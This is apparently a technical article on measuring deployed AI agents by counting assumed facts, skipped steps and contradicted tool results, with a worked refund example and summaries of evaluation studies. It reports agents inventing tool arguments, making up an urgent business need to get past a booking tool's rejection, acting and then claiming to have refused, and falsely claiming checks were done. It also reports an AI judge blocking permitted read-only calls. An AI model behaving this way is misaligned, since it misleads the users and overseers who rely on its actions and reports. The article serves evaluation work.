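# Coarse behavioural metrics for deployed AI agents: counting assumed facts, skipped steps and contradicted tool results

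## What an agent run records and what a coarse metric counts

A coarse behavioural metric measures how often an AI agent makes a simple, recognisable kind of mistake, as a share of its runs or of its opportunities to make that mistake. Three kinds are simple enough to count in almost any deployment. The agent may rely on a value it never looked up (an assumed fact), leave out an action the written procedure requires (a skipped step), or state or do something that conflicts with a result it already has (a contradiction). These counts don't grade the work as a whole, but companies that use agents for refunds, code changes or research reports resort to them because they often cannot tell whether an individual run produced good work. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 63% reported low confidence that a new model improved their product,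 and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it.

### The loop and its trace

An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions such as a database query or a payment. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and its arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the tool result to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a final reply or the harness stops it at a limit. A run is one attempt at one task, from the request to the end of the loop.

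The harness can substantially affect an agent's score. On AlphaEval's 94 commercial tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in the Claude Code harness and 53.45 in the Codex harness. A rate therefore applies to a model and harness together, and a team that changes either would need to measure the rate again.

The trace is the stored record of a run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Production systems often keep less. They usually store the trace as a tree of spans, where each span is the timed record of one operation. The run is at the root, and every model call and tool call sits beneath it. A guide to observing agents from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) includes a sample span for one search of a bug tracker, with the tool's name, the parent span's identifier, a duration of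 1,247 milliseconds, the status "ok", a one-line summary of the result, and a placeholder where privacy software has removed the arguments. This span is enough to establish that the call took place, but not whether the agent guessed the arguments. OpenTelemetry, the open standard behind much of this recording, has separate fields for a call's arguments, its result and the agent's instructions. A team that wants to count assumed facts needs all three.

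Telemetry is the wider term for everything a deployed system records about its own operation, including traces, error rates, response times and costs. Conventional telemetry was built for services that either answer or crash. But an agent can call the wrong tool, or work for ten minutes from stale data, and still finish with a status code indicating success.

### A refund with three faults

Suppose a shop's support agent has a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, check that the item is eligible for a refund, refund the amount the system authorises, and report truthfully what happened. A customer writes that a kettle leaks and asks for a refund. The trace of the run contains six events.

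| Event | Content | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Refund for a leaking kettle, order 5512, with the customer's email address | |
| 2. Identity tool | Call with the email address; result: match | |
| 3. Order tool | Call with order 5512; result: a kettle at $45.00 and a toaster at $30.00, without product codes | |
| 4. Refund tool, call | Order 5512, product code KT-200 | Assumed fact: KT-200 appears nowhere earlier. Skipped step: no eligibility check comes before the call |
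| 5. Refund tool, result | Success; $38.50, net of a promotional discount | |
| 6. Final reply | A statement that $45.00 is on its way to the customer | Contradiction: the refund tool returned $38.50 |

The agent guessed the code KT-200, and the guess happened to work. The code still counts as an assumed fact because the definition concerns where a value came from, and this one was not in the request, the instructions or any tool result. The $45.00 is a different kind of error. That figure is the kettle's price in the order record, so the agent did not invent it, but it is wrong because a later, more authoritative result gave another amount. A detector that only searched the trace for the number would find it and pass the reply as supported.

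### Event, denominator, detector

To turn one of these faults into a metric, a team has to settle an event definition, a denominator and a detector. For the missing eligibility check, the event might be "a call to the refund tool with no earlier eligibility check for the same order". The denominator is the set of opportunities, here perhaps every run that contains a refund call; counting over all runs instead can give a much lower rate from the same faults. The detector is whatever reads the trace and raises the flag: a few lines of code in this case, and elsewhere a trained classifier, a second language model or a person. The metric is then

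rate = (opportunities that the detector flags) ÷ (all opportunities in the sample).

*From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, provides an example much like the refund one. Its premature action rate is the share of test episodes in which the agent first attempts a consequential action before completing the required investigation. A fixed program containing each case's requirements decides whether the investigation was complete. Each episode adds at most one to the numerator and one to the denominator, so a run with many tool calls cannot dominate the rate.

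People tend to report a rate without describing the detector that produced it, though the rate depends on the detector as well as the agent. *Soei* (2026), a study of coding agents, covers 893 episodes in which an agent edited code. The first version of its classifier labelled 42.1% of them as ending without verification, and a later version labelled 25.1% of the same episodes that way. A team that upgraded its detector between two monthly reports could easily announce a large improvement in its agent when the agent had not changed.

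Sometimes the problem is the choice of event to count, and a better detector can't fix it. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents school arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in about 15% of calls, then tried to record whether the agents verified its results. Their rule counted a verification whenever an agent sent the same expression to the calculator again, so it also counted agents stuck in a loop. A human reviewer agreed with the rule on 67 of 81 traces, but the reviewer had found no verification in 75 of them, so a detector that never flagged anything would have matched the reviewer more often.

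Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here p_o is 0.83 and p_e is 0.76, which gives a kappa of 0.29. Two further annotators, who worked on 40 traces without seeing any labels, agreed with each other no better: 0.29 again. "The agent genuinely verified the result" is apparently not something that people can read reliably from a trace. "The agent called the refund tool before the eligibility tool" is, and this is most of the case for coarse definitions.

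### Success rates and failure taxonomies

The more familiar measure is the task success rate, the share of runs that reach the right outcome. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A booking agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. To compute a success rate, someone must know the right outcome for every task. Test suites specify it, but for live requests usually nobody has written it down, and doing so is slow. Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each partner company, meeting at least weekly and going through three or four rounds of revision, to produce 94 tasks from seven companies. Several partners raised their standards during the process.

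The three coarse counts don't require knowing the right answer to the task. Comparing an action with everything earlier in the run reveals an assumed fact, comparing the run with the written procedure reveals a skipped step, and comparing a statement with a tool result reveals a contradiction. However, the counts don't always track the success rate. A check on the final state would pass the kettle run because the refund was processed, even though the run contained violations. A run with none of the three faults can still end in a useless answer.

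A failure taxonomy, by contrast, aims to name all the ways in which runs go wrong. The standard historical example is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It covers systems in which several agents divide the work and exchange messages. The researchers read traces from such systems, counted any run that missed its objective as a failure, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the task. The modes are quite specific and include repeating a step, losing the conversation history, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88. The sample is small, but the result suggests that careful readers with shared definitions can apply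 14 categories consistently. The researchers used a language model to label larger volumes of traces.

Such fine categories are harder to apply in a new setting because they depend on the architecture of the systems that produced them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy for teams in which each agent keeps its own private state, and matches its modes to those of MAST. The match is approximate and many-to-one. Three MAST modes (lost history, repeated steps and reset conversations) presuppose a shared process, so they do not arise in these teams. Similarly, "ignored another agent's input" cannot apply to a support desk with a single agent.

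AlphaEval offers a list of failure types closer to commercial work. Lu and colleagues drew six types from the failures on its tasks, and comparing them with the three coarse counts gives a fair idea of how much the counts leave out.

| Failure type in AlphaEval | Example | Coarse count that would register it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade dependency | A wrong first date in a clinical trial schedule shifts every later visit | Assumed fact or contradiction, depending on whether a document the agent opened gives the date |
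| Subjective judgement | An agent reads qualifications off a CV but misjudges soft skills | None |
| Information retrieval | Figures from an old funding round stand in for those of a newer one | Assumed fact, if no retrieved page contains them |
| Inconsistency across sections | A market is worth $50 billion on one page and $80 billion two pages later | None, unless a tool result settles the figure |
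| Misread constraints | An agent offers a "best effort" purchase plan when no plan can meet the requirements | Contradiction, if a tool has already reported that no plan exists; otherwise usually none |
| Format | A reasonable analysis arrives in a form that the next system cannot use | None, unless the procedure requires a format check |

The three counts suit work that consists of looking things up, following a procedure and reporting the result. A refund desk would therefore learn a good deal from them, while a recruitment firm would learn little.

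### What three categories gain and lose

Broad categories are somewhat easier to agree on than fine ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used 3,211 failed debates between agents to build a taxonomy with six parent categories, each divided into finer ones. On a sample of 200, the annotators' overlap, measured as the labels they had in common divided by all the labels they used, was 0.82 for parent categories and 0.73 for fine ones. The automatic labels scored 0.91 and 0.84 against the settled human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of this gain is arithmetic, since two annotators who choose different fine labels under the same parent still agree at the parent level, but it is useful to a team that wants a stable number.

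Sample size is the more practical consideration. If 60 faults in a month are spread evenly over three categories, each category has 20, with random variation of about four or five either way. If they are spread over 14 categories, each has about four, with variation of about two. Variation of half the count would hide most changes to the agent.

Merging narrow failure labels into broad categories makes it harder for a team to diagnose failures. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, the broad category of recovery failures was 2.6 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, while one narrow label, persistent wrong framing, was 7.5 times as common. Merging can hide the labels most strongly associated with failure among more common, less harmful ones. A count of skipped eligibility checks also does not distinguish an agent whose instructions omitted the check from one that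 lost track of it after a long conversation, and the two need different fixes. AAIF proposes a compromise, a working list of nine failure types that includes guessed parameters, misread tool results and skipped checks. It warns that a large taxonomy nobody applies is worse than a small one in regular use. That seems right for routine counting, and a team can still sort a sample of its flags more finely when it wants to know the cause.

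### Counting an event once

Categories can still overlap after they are merged into coarser ones. Pitre and colleagues found that the same behaviour, an agent drifting away from its answer, could belong under consensus or recovery depending on its part in the failure. In the kettle run, the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility and so also assumed the kettle was eligible, which makes the lapse both a skipped step and an assumed fact. If the final reply had promised $50.00, a figure that appears nowhere in the trace, it would have counted as both an assumed fact and a contradicted tool result.

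One workable rule is to count two faults as one event if correcting one would have removed the other. Running the eligibility check would have settled eligibility, so the missing check and the unexamined assumption count once. The check would not have supplied the product code, so the guess at KT-200 counts separately, even though both faults are in the same tool call. An event that still fits two definitions counts as a contradiction if a tool result conflicts with it, otherwise as a skipped step if the procedure required the missing action, and otherwise as an assumed fact. Assumed facts come last because they are defined by a lack of support, while a reviewer can point to a conflicting result in the trace or a required step in the procedure.

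The rule should specify how to count repeated values. If the agent had passed KT-200 to three more tools, the trace would contain four calls with an unsupported value but only one guess, so the count should stay at one, recorded at the first appearance. Otherwise, in the clinical trial schedule in AlphaEval, a single wrong date would count as a new fault at every later visit, and the agents that produced the longest schedules would appear to be the worst.

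## Counting assumed facts

To count assumed facts, a team has to check whether each value or claim the agent relied on came from the request, the instructions or an earlier tool result.

### Matching values to sources

The basic procedure is a text search that works on any trace containing the arguments and results of tool calls.

1. For each tool call or reply, collect everything the agent had received by then: the user's messages, the instructions, the tool descriptions and the full tool results. Leave out whatever the agent wrote itself.
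2. Extract the values the agent used. In a tool call these are the arguments. In a reply they are the numbers, dates, names and identifiers.
3. Search the collected text for each value, first exactly and then in other formats.
4. Compare the values that remain with the defaults in the tool's description.
5. Flag whatever is left, once, at its first appearance.

Step 3 needs precise rules, and *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a set that a team could adopt almost unchanged. The search is case-sensitive. A number counts as found only if no letter, digit or decimal point touches it, so 10 does not match 2010 or 10.5. A string of fewer than four characters counts only if no letter or digit touches it. A list counts when all its elements are found. A second pass accepts the same date, number or yes/no value in a different format.

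Ma and colleagues also search the agent's own earlier calls for the source of a value. This suits their purpose of studying AI judges, but here it would count a guess as sourced once the agent repeated it. The invented product code KT-200 from the refund run would pass the second time the agent used it. Leaving those calls out can flag legitimate values, because agents often reuse their own. In one test, they traced 167 correct values to earlier steps, and 82 of them came from a previous call by the agent, slightly more than came from tool results. Flagging a value only at its first appearance solves most of this problem, because the check then applies to the call that introduced the value.

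The search should exclude many arguments. An agent composes the body of an email itself, so most of the words will have no source, but the recipient's address should have one. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends checking only the parameters whose values ought to come from the context. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a study of agents for genome design, uses an even narrower rule that covers only fields that a tool alone could fill. It counts a concrete number in one of these fields as a fabrication if no tool result supports it, and "unknown" or "N/A" as a refusal. This rule misses most kinds of assumption, but a few lines of code can apply it and anyone can recheck the labels.

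A harness can also record the origin of each value during the run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends linking sources, arguments, outputs and later uses in a single chain. Few teams keep such records, so most will have to search the trace for each value's origin.

### Values without a matching source

A value can lack a match and still be perfectly reasonable. Five cases come up often enough to need a rule before counting starts.

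| Case | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Derived value | An order total of $75.00, from items at $45.00 and $30.00 | Sourced, if a script or reviewer can reproduce the calculation |
| Common knowledge | "LHR" for London Heathrow | Sourced, if the value is the same for every customer and company |
| Default | Currency "USD", which the tool's description gives as the default | Sourced, unless the request points to another value |
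| Paraphrase | "The leaky kettle" for an item listed as "Electric kettle 1.7 L" | Sourced, after a reviewer or AI judge confirms the match |
| Stated assumption | "I assume you want the money back on the original card" | An assumed fact, in a separate column |

The evidence supports treating defaults as sourced. On one set of single requests, Ma and colleagues found that 77% of the values matching a default were correct, compared with 75% of those visible in the conversation. On a set of financial queries, 45% of the values with no source were correct, compared with 97.5% of visible ones. However, the researchers had deliberately made half the calls in that set wrong by changing one argument in each, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often a deployed agent guesses correctly.

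Derived values are harder to check. If a script tries every sum and difference of two numbers in the trace, an invented amount could easily match one by chance, because 20 numbers form 190 pairs, which give up to 380 sums and differences. It seems safer to allow only the calculations that the task calls for, such as price minus discount, or to give the agent a calculator so that the result enters the trace.

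If the agent states an assumption before it acts, the customer can correct it, but a statement made after an irreversible payment comes too late. A team could reasonably leave assumptions stated before the action out of its headline count, but it should include those stated afterwards.

### Invented tool arguments

The clearest kind of assumed fact is a tool argument that the agent made up. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, found an extreme example in manufacturing. They gave agents ten tools for reading the output of software that monitors metal welding and asked them questions about small batches of welds, such as which of eight had the largest displacement signal. They computed the correct answers from the same software, so every error came from how the agent gathered or combined the results.

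One of the tools took no arguments and summarised the sensor readings for the last weld the agent had loaded. In one run, OpenAI's o4-mini called it eight times and supplied invented sensor readings on seven of those calls. The harness rejected all seven with an explicit error, so the agent had a real summary for only one weld, but the agent still named a winner. Values that an agent asserts after a tool has failed can also count as contradictions. In further runs with nine rewordings of the question, the agent invented arguments on 87 calls.

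A source search would find these readings easily, whereas they would be hard to detect from o4-mini's score of 17 out of 18 in the main test. But the search would have missed most of the failures in this study. Ajenifujah and colleagues replayed 72 attempts and found 15 failures, only one of which involved invented arguments. In nine others, two GPT-4.1 models loaded all eight welds before reading any of them. The tools kept only the last weld loaded, so every reading described that one, and the agents then answered with the first weld on the list. The search would not have flagged this answer, because the weld's number was in the request.

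### Acting before inspecting

Agents also guess things that they could have looked up. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces by hand, covering 30 runs of each of ten tasks by three models: IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. The tasks involved files, data tables and databases. Roig identified four recurring patterns:

- acting without first checking the data;
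- replacing a missing item with a plausible substitute;
- using irrelevant data because it was there;
- breaking down under load, with malformed calls or endless repetition.

Acting without checking and substituting missing items both involve assumed facts. The other two patterns mostly need different counts.

In the database tasks, the agents had a tool that returned the schema, the list of tables and columns. Granite tended to skip it and query a table called "orders", but the table's name was "enterprise_orders". The database returned an error, and in 13 of 30 runs of the simplest task Granite then looked up the schema and reached the right answer. When instructed to look up the schema first, it succeeded in 30 of 30 runs.

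A wrong table name produces an error, but a wrong filter value may not. On a longer task, Granite filtered for the region "SW" without checking which region names the database used. The query ran without an error, matched nothing and returned zero, which the agent reported as its answer. This kind of guess is more dangerous because nothing in the run exposes it. A team would do well to count the guesses that an agent corrected after an error separately from those that reached the final result.

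Even DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, was inconsistent. It checked the region codes in 27 of 30 runs of the simple database task and succeeded in all 30, but on a version with six questions it succeeded in only 14. In some failures, it correctly found that a company was missing from the database but then used the figures of a similarly named company. A hint to inspect the schema and answer zero for missing companies raised its average from 53% to 87.5%.

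The source search would flag "orders" and "SW", but it would miss the substitute company's name, which came from a tool result. Roig found that two of the models read "orders above 24734" as a condition on the order number instead of the amount. The search would miss this mistake too, because the number was in the request and the column was in the schema, and the agent had assumed the connection between them. Catching it requires comparing the whole query with the request.

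Roig does not report how often each pattern occurred overall, and the three models tested are now well behind the best ones, so the study is more useful for defining events than for predicting how often they occur.

### Filling a gap instead of asking

Sometimes only the person making the request knows the missing fact, so no tool can supply it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 coding and database tasks built around such gaps. Annotators took tasks that models could already solve and introduced three to five gaps into each. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguities and 22% were contradictions. One database task, for instance, is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

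The agents had a tool for asking questions of a human, simulated by a language model. If a question targeted one of the gaps, the tool returned the missing information; otherwise it returned "irrelevant question". Most gaps became visible only while the agent was working on the task. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the task description.

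The table gives the results for the database tasks. A pass means at least one success in three attempts.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
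| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

None of the four models passed more than 9.4% of the coding tasks, although each passed at least 67% with full information. GPT-5.5 did best in the study's longer list of models, with 29% across both kinds of task.

These figures probably overstate the harm from assumptions in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill by convention, for example with three retries or port 8080. Many gaps in real tasks have an obvious answer. A team could apply the same distinction to the common-knowledge exemption, and might exempt port 8080 but not a specific colour code or a timeout in milliseconds.

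The researchers also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify more than 3,600 failed traces. The GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs. On the database tasks, between 72% and 100% of their tool-use failures were calls to a nonexistent tool or to the right tool with wrong parameters. In one trace, GPT-5.4 had access to a note saying that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database, but queried the column anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem. In nine of the 20 failures (45%) that the judge attributed to pursuing the wrong goal or fabricating information, Opus recognised that it was stuck but still submitted an answer, though 20 traces is a small sample.

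The study reports a kappa of 0.928 for this classification, which measures the judge's consistency when it classified the same traces again, not its accuracy. A judge that consistently misclassified invented values as faulty reasoning could score just as highly. Trinh and colleagues reviewed random samples by hand and refined the definitions until they saw no systematic disagreement, but they give no figure for the judge's agreement with people.

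*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to act and when to refuse or ask. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ by one change to the request, the tools or the data, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. Across 17 models, agents passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. It did better when the request lacked a necessary parameter (69.4%) than when the request could refer to more than one action (33.3%).

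The researchers compared what the agents did with what they told the user. On tasks that called for restraint, agents held back and explained why in 59.9% of runs, and simply went ahead in 19.7%. In 17.8% they took no harmful action but never told the user about the problem. In the remaining 2.6% they acted first and then claimed to have refused. In one example, an agent cancels a flight before it notices that the rebooking instructions contradict each other. If the detector counted any expression of doubt as a stated assumption, it would miss this case, so it needs to record whether the doubt came before the action.

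Sometimes the request leaves the action itself unspecified. An agent told to "handle it" may pay a bill using the payee and amount from the bill, so every value has a source. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* still classifies the payment as misaligned, because the request did not establish that the agent should pay.

### Needless questions

An agent could reduce its count of assumed facts to zero by asking about everything, but customers would soon stop using it. The usual remedy is to count needless questions as well. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, marks a question as unnecessary if the task already contains the answer, and as redundant if the agent has asked it before.

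A team that has collected the sources for assumed facts can also use them to find needless questions, in which the agent asks for a value that the sources already contain. Searching the sources won't identify questions about details that are missing but make no difference, so a person or an AI judge has to read a sample of the remaining questions.

Agents can ask too few questions and still ask many unnecessary ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, only 24% of 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. On the information tasks, where most of the omissions were, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in only 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

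Simple rules for when an agent should ask questions tend to reduce wrong assumptions but add needless questions, or the reverse. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) had agents turn written engineering briefs into design calculations. Allowing the agents to ask questions corrected six misreadings but also led to 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. When the agents could ask only about items they had labelled "assumed", they asked no needless questions but produced three fewer correct outcomes, because they often didn't ask about the items they had labelled. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that database agents stop asking too early and do better when they must ask a fixed number of questions, although larger quotas lead to more questions that don't matter.

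Asking more questions does not always improve results, even when information is missing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to choose which questions to ask on software tasks, and the model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. How often an agent asks also depends heavily on its harness. In *AM-Bench* (2026), the rate at which agents asked for information varied about twice as much between harnesses (standard deviation 7.4 percentage points) as between models (3.9 points).

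How many needless questions a team should accept depends on the cost of a wrong guess. Suppose a refund desk receives 1,000 requests, and 200 of them leave out an essential detail, such as which of two kettles is faulty. Half of the agent's silent guesses are wrong, and each question costs $1 in time and patience. The team compares three versions of the agent.

| Agent | Gaps filled silently | Useful questions | Needless questions | Total cost if a wrong refund costs $20 | Total cost if it costs $60 |
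|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 200 | 0 | 0 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Asks selectively | 50 | 150 | 40 | $690 | $1,690 |
| Asks freely | 20 | 180 | 400 | $780 | $1,180 |

The agent that asks freely ranks first if only assumed facts are counted, and the agent that never asks ranks first if only needless questions are. The selective agent is the cheapest when a wrong refund costs $20, but above $26, the agent that asks freely is cheaper.

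Trinh and colleagues combine the two errors in a single score, Ask-F1. If precision is the share of questions that hit a gap and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, then

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The score penalises indiscriminate asking. An agent that covers 80% of the gaps with only 8% precision scores 14.5%. In the refund example, the selective agent scores 0.77 and the one that asks freely scores 0.46. These scores are the same whether a wrong refund costs $20 or $60, but that difference in cost changes which agent is cheaper. A team that knows roughly what its errors cost is therefore better off keeping the two counts separate.

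## Counting skipped steps

To count skipped steps, a team first has to turn its written procedure into rules that a program can check against a trace. The rules have to spell out details that a manual can leave to an experienced employee. For example, the refund desk's instruction to check that an item is eligible does not specify which tool call counts as checking, whether one check covers the whole order, or what to do when the eligibility tool is down.

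### From a procedure to rules

Most rules take one of four forms:

- a required call, such as an identity check in every run that pays a refund;
- an order, such as looking up the purchase before refunding it;
- a condition, such as refunding an item only if the system reports it as eligible;
- a final verification, such as confirming that the payment went through before telling the customer.

Three rules cover most of the refund desk's procedure. The table applies them to the run in which the agent refunded a leaking kettle.

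| Rule | Opportunity | Passes if | Kettle run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each refund call | An earlier identity check returned a match for this customer | Pass (event 2) |
| Eligibility | Each refund call | An earlier eligibility check returned "eligible" for the same item | Fail: no check before event 4 |
| Confirmation | Each reply announcing a refund | An earlier refund call for the same item returned "success" | Pass (event 5) |

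The run has one skipped step in three opportunities. It passes the confirmation rule even though the reply gives the wrong amount, because that rule only covers whether a refund took place. Checking the first two rules requires only the tool calls and their results, while checking the third also requires a phrase search or an AI judge to recognise a reply that announces a refund.

A short script can apply the eligibility rule. It reads the events in order, keeps a list of the items that the tool has reported as eligible, and flags any refund call for an item that is not on the list. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built a system that checks an agent's calls against a manual while the agent works. They write rules of this kind in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The eligibility rule would be

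G(refund(x) → O eligible(x)),

where x is the item, G means "at every point in the run" and O means "now or earlier".

Several conventions from MENTOR are just as useful for counting. The check and the action must concern the same thing. The kettle's order also contained a toaster, so a rule that matched only the order number would count a check on the toaster as the check for the kettle's refund. A failed call doesn't count as completing a step, so if an eligibility check times out, that step is still missing. Any permitted exception, such as a supervisor's approval, must be written into the rule, because a script can't infer it.

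Evidence that a condition is met also needs to come from a trustworthy source. In one of MENTOR's travel tasks, the manual allowed business class on short flights only for an urgent business need. When the booking tool rejected a business-class request that lacked one, agents often made up an urgent need and tried again. A rule that only checked for a stated reason would pass these bookings, so the rule should require the reason to come from the traveller's request.

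Applying a rule too widely is equally easy. Anand and colleagues describe an airline task whose manual required the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking. An AI judge meant to enforce the manual also applied this requirement to read-only searches, and blocked dozens of calls in a row until the agent ran out of attempts. The trigger should therefore name the specific actions the rule covers.

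A run automatically passes a conditional rule if the rule's trigger never occurs. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026), a related project that generates compliance tests from manuals, therefore separates two kinds of ordering check. One passes when the action never happens, and the other fails unless both calls are present. The first suits the eligibility rule, since many runs properly end without a refund. The denominator of the skipped-step rate should also exclude those runs, because otherwise an agent could lower its rate by refusing more refunds.

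*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), advises against writing down the whole ideal sequence for a complex task and flagging every departure from it, because an agent may take an unexpected but correct path. It recommends starting with one observable action that an agent recently missed, such as running the validator on a build file before declaring the work complete. Anthropic also warns against overspecifying the tools that an agent should call. For the refund desk, this means writing rules about what must come before a payment and letting the agent look up either the customer or the order first.

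### Missing, misordered, redundant and claimed steps

A run can depart from a procedure in four ways that call for different treatment.

| Departure | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent pays the refund and never checks eligibility | Skipped step |
| Misordered | The agent pays the refund, then checks eligibility | Skipped step, with the label "late" |
| Redundant | The agent checks the same item three times, then pays | Not a skipped step; a separate count of wasted calls |
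| Claimed but never executed | The reply assures the customer that the kettle passed the eligibility check, but the trace contains no check | Skipped step, with the label "false claim" |

Google's *Evals for WebMCP*, a guide to testing tools that websites offer to agents, uses a shopping cart to illustrate skipped steps and steps in the wrong order. An agent that goes straight to checkout without adding the item has skipped a step, while one that checks out and then adds the item has the order wrong. The guide suggests different remedies for the two errors, since a skipped tool may have an unclear description or be unavailable at that moment, whereas a wrong order may come from tools whose descriptions overlap.

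A late eligibility check still counts as skipped, because the agent paid before checking. Labelling it as late is still useful, since a late check gives the shop a chance to notice the mistake. Redundant checks take time and money but don't break the procedure, unless the action is risky to repeat. A rule against giving a patient the same medicine twice made sense in MANTRA, but MANTRA removed similar rules for laboratory tests because the manual did not clearly limit them to one.

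The false claim is the most serious of the four for the customer, who has no reason to ask for a check that has supposedly happened. It counts once, as a skipped step, because no tool result contradicts it. The agent's own account should never count as evidence that a step took place. If the trace may be missing some calls, a reviewer needs to confirm that the check didn't happen before calling the claim false.

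### Lookups that agents leave out

MANTRA provides evidence on how common these departures are. Anand and colleagues used six manuals, covering company purchasing, aircraft cabin safety, three customer service desks and the medical tasks in a video game. GPT-5.4 read a passage from a manual and wrote a realistic request, along with the checks that a compliant run should pass.

Because a model wrote the checks, they could contain errors. To help find them, the model separately described the same passage as a "world model", a list of what must be true before each tool call and what changes afterwards. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, then looked for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the two versions disagreed. In one case, the checks for buying a computer monitor required calls to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but allowed them in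 either order. The solver found a sequence that assigned the worker first, which passed the checks but violated the world model. The system then added the requirement that the inventory lookup had to come first.

The system repeated this for up to five rounds. To find checks that were too strict, it also searched for sequences that the world model allowed and only one check rejected. Of 703 generated test cases, 285 passed the solver's tests and a final inspection by the researchers. Agreement between the two versions does not prove that either matches the manual, since the same model could misread a passage twice, although the researchers found no such case. A team with a dozen rules could get much of the benefit without a solver by asking two people to mark the same invented traces as compliant or not and then discuss their disagreements.

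Six models then attempted each of the 285 tasks five times, and failed 10,895 checks in total.

| Reason for the failed check | Share |
|---|---|
| A required call was missing | 58% |
| The other call that an ordering check depends on was missing | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted alternatives | 1% |

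Missing calls account for 76% of the failures, and most of them were lookups. Agents most often failed to look up item details (615 failures) and order details (357) in the retail tasks, and to check inventory (449) in the purchasing tasks. Many of the forbidden calls also involved a skipped lookup, as when an agent created a purchase order without first checking the stock.

One retail task was to swap an item in an existing order. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and correctly stopped. Two smaller models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, looked up the order once and immediately tried to change it, also in all five attempts.

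The 76% is a share of failed checks, not of runs, and one omission can fail several checks. A call with the wrong arguments also counts as missing, so some of these agents did look something up, but chose the wrong item. Most of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the best current agents may skip fewer steps. However, missing required calls were the largest category for every model and in every domain.

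The researchers also propose a simpler count, the share of attempts in which an agent changes something before it has read anything. Qwen3.6 never did this in the airline and retail tasks, where it performed best. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 also never did it in the retail tasks, yet they succeeded in only about 29% of attempts. The count misses failures like the item swap, where the agent read one record before it acted but skipped the lookups that mattered. Checking whether an agent made a specific lookup before a specific action is more informative.

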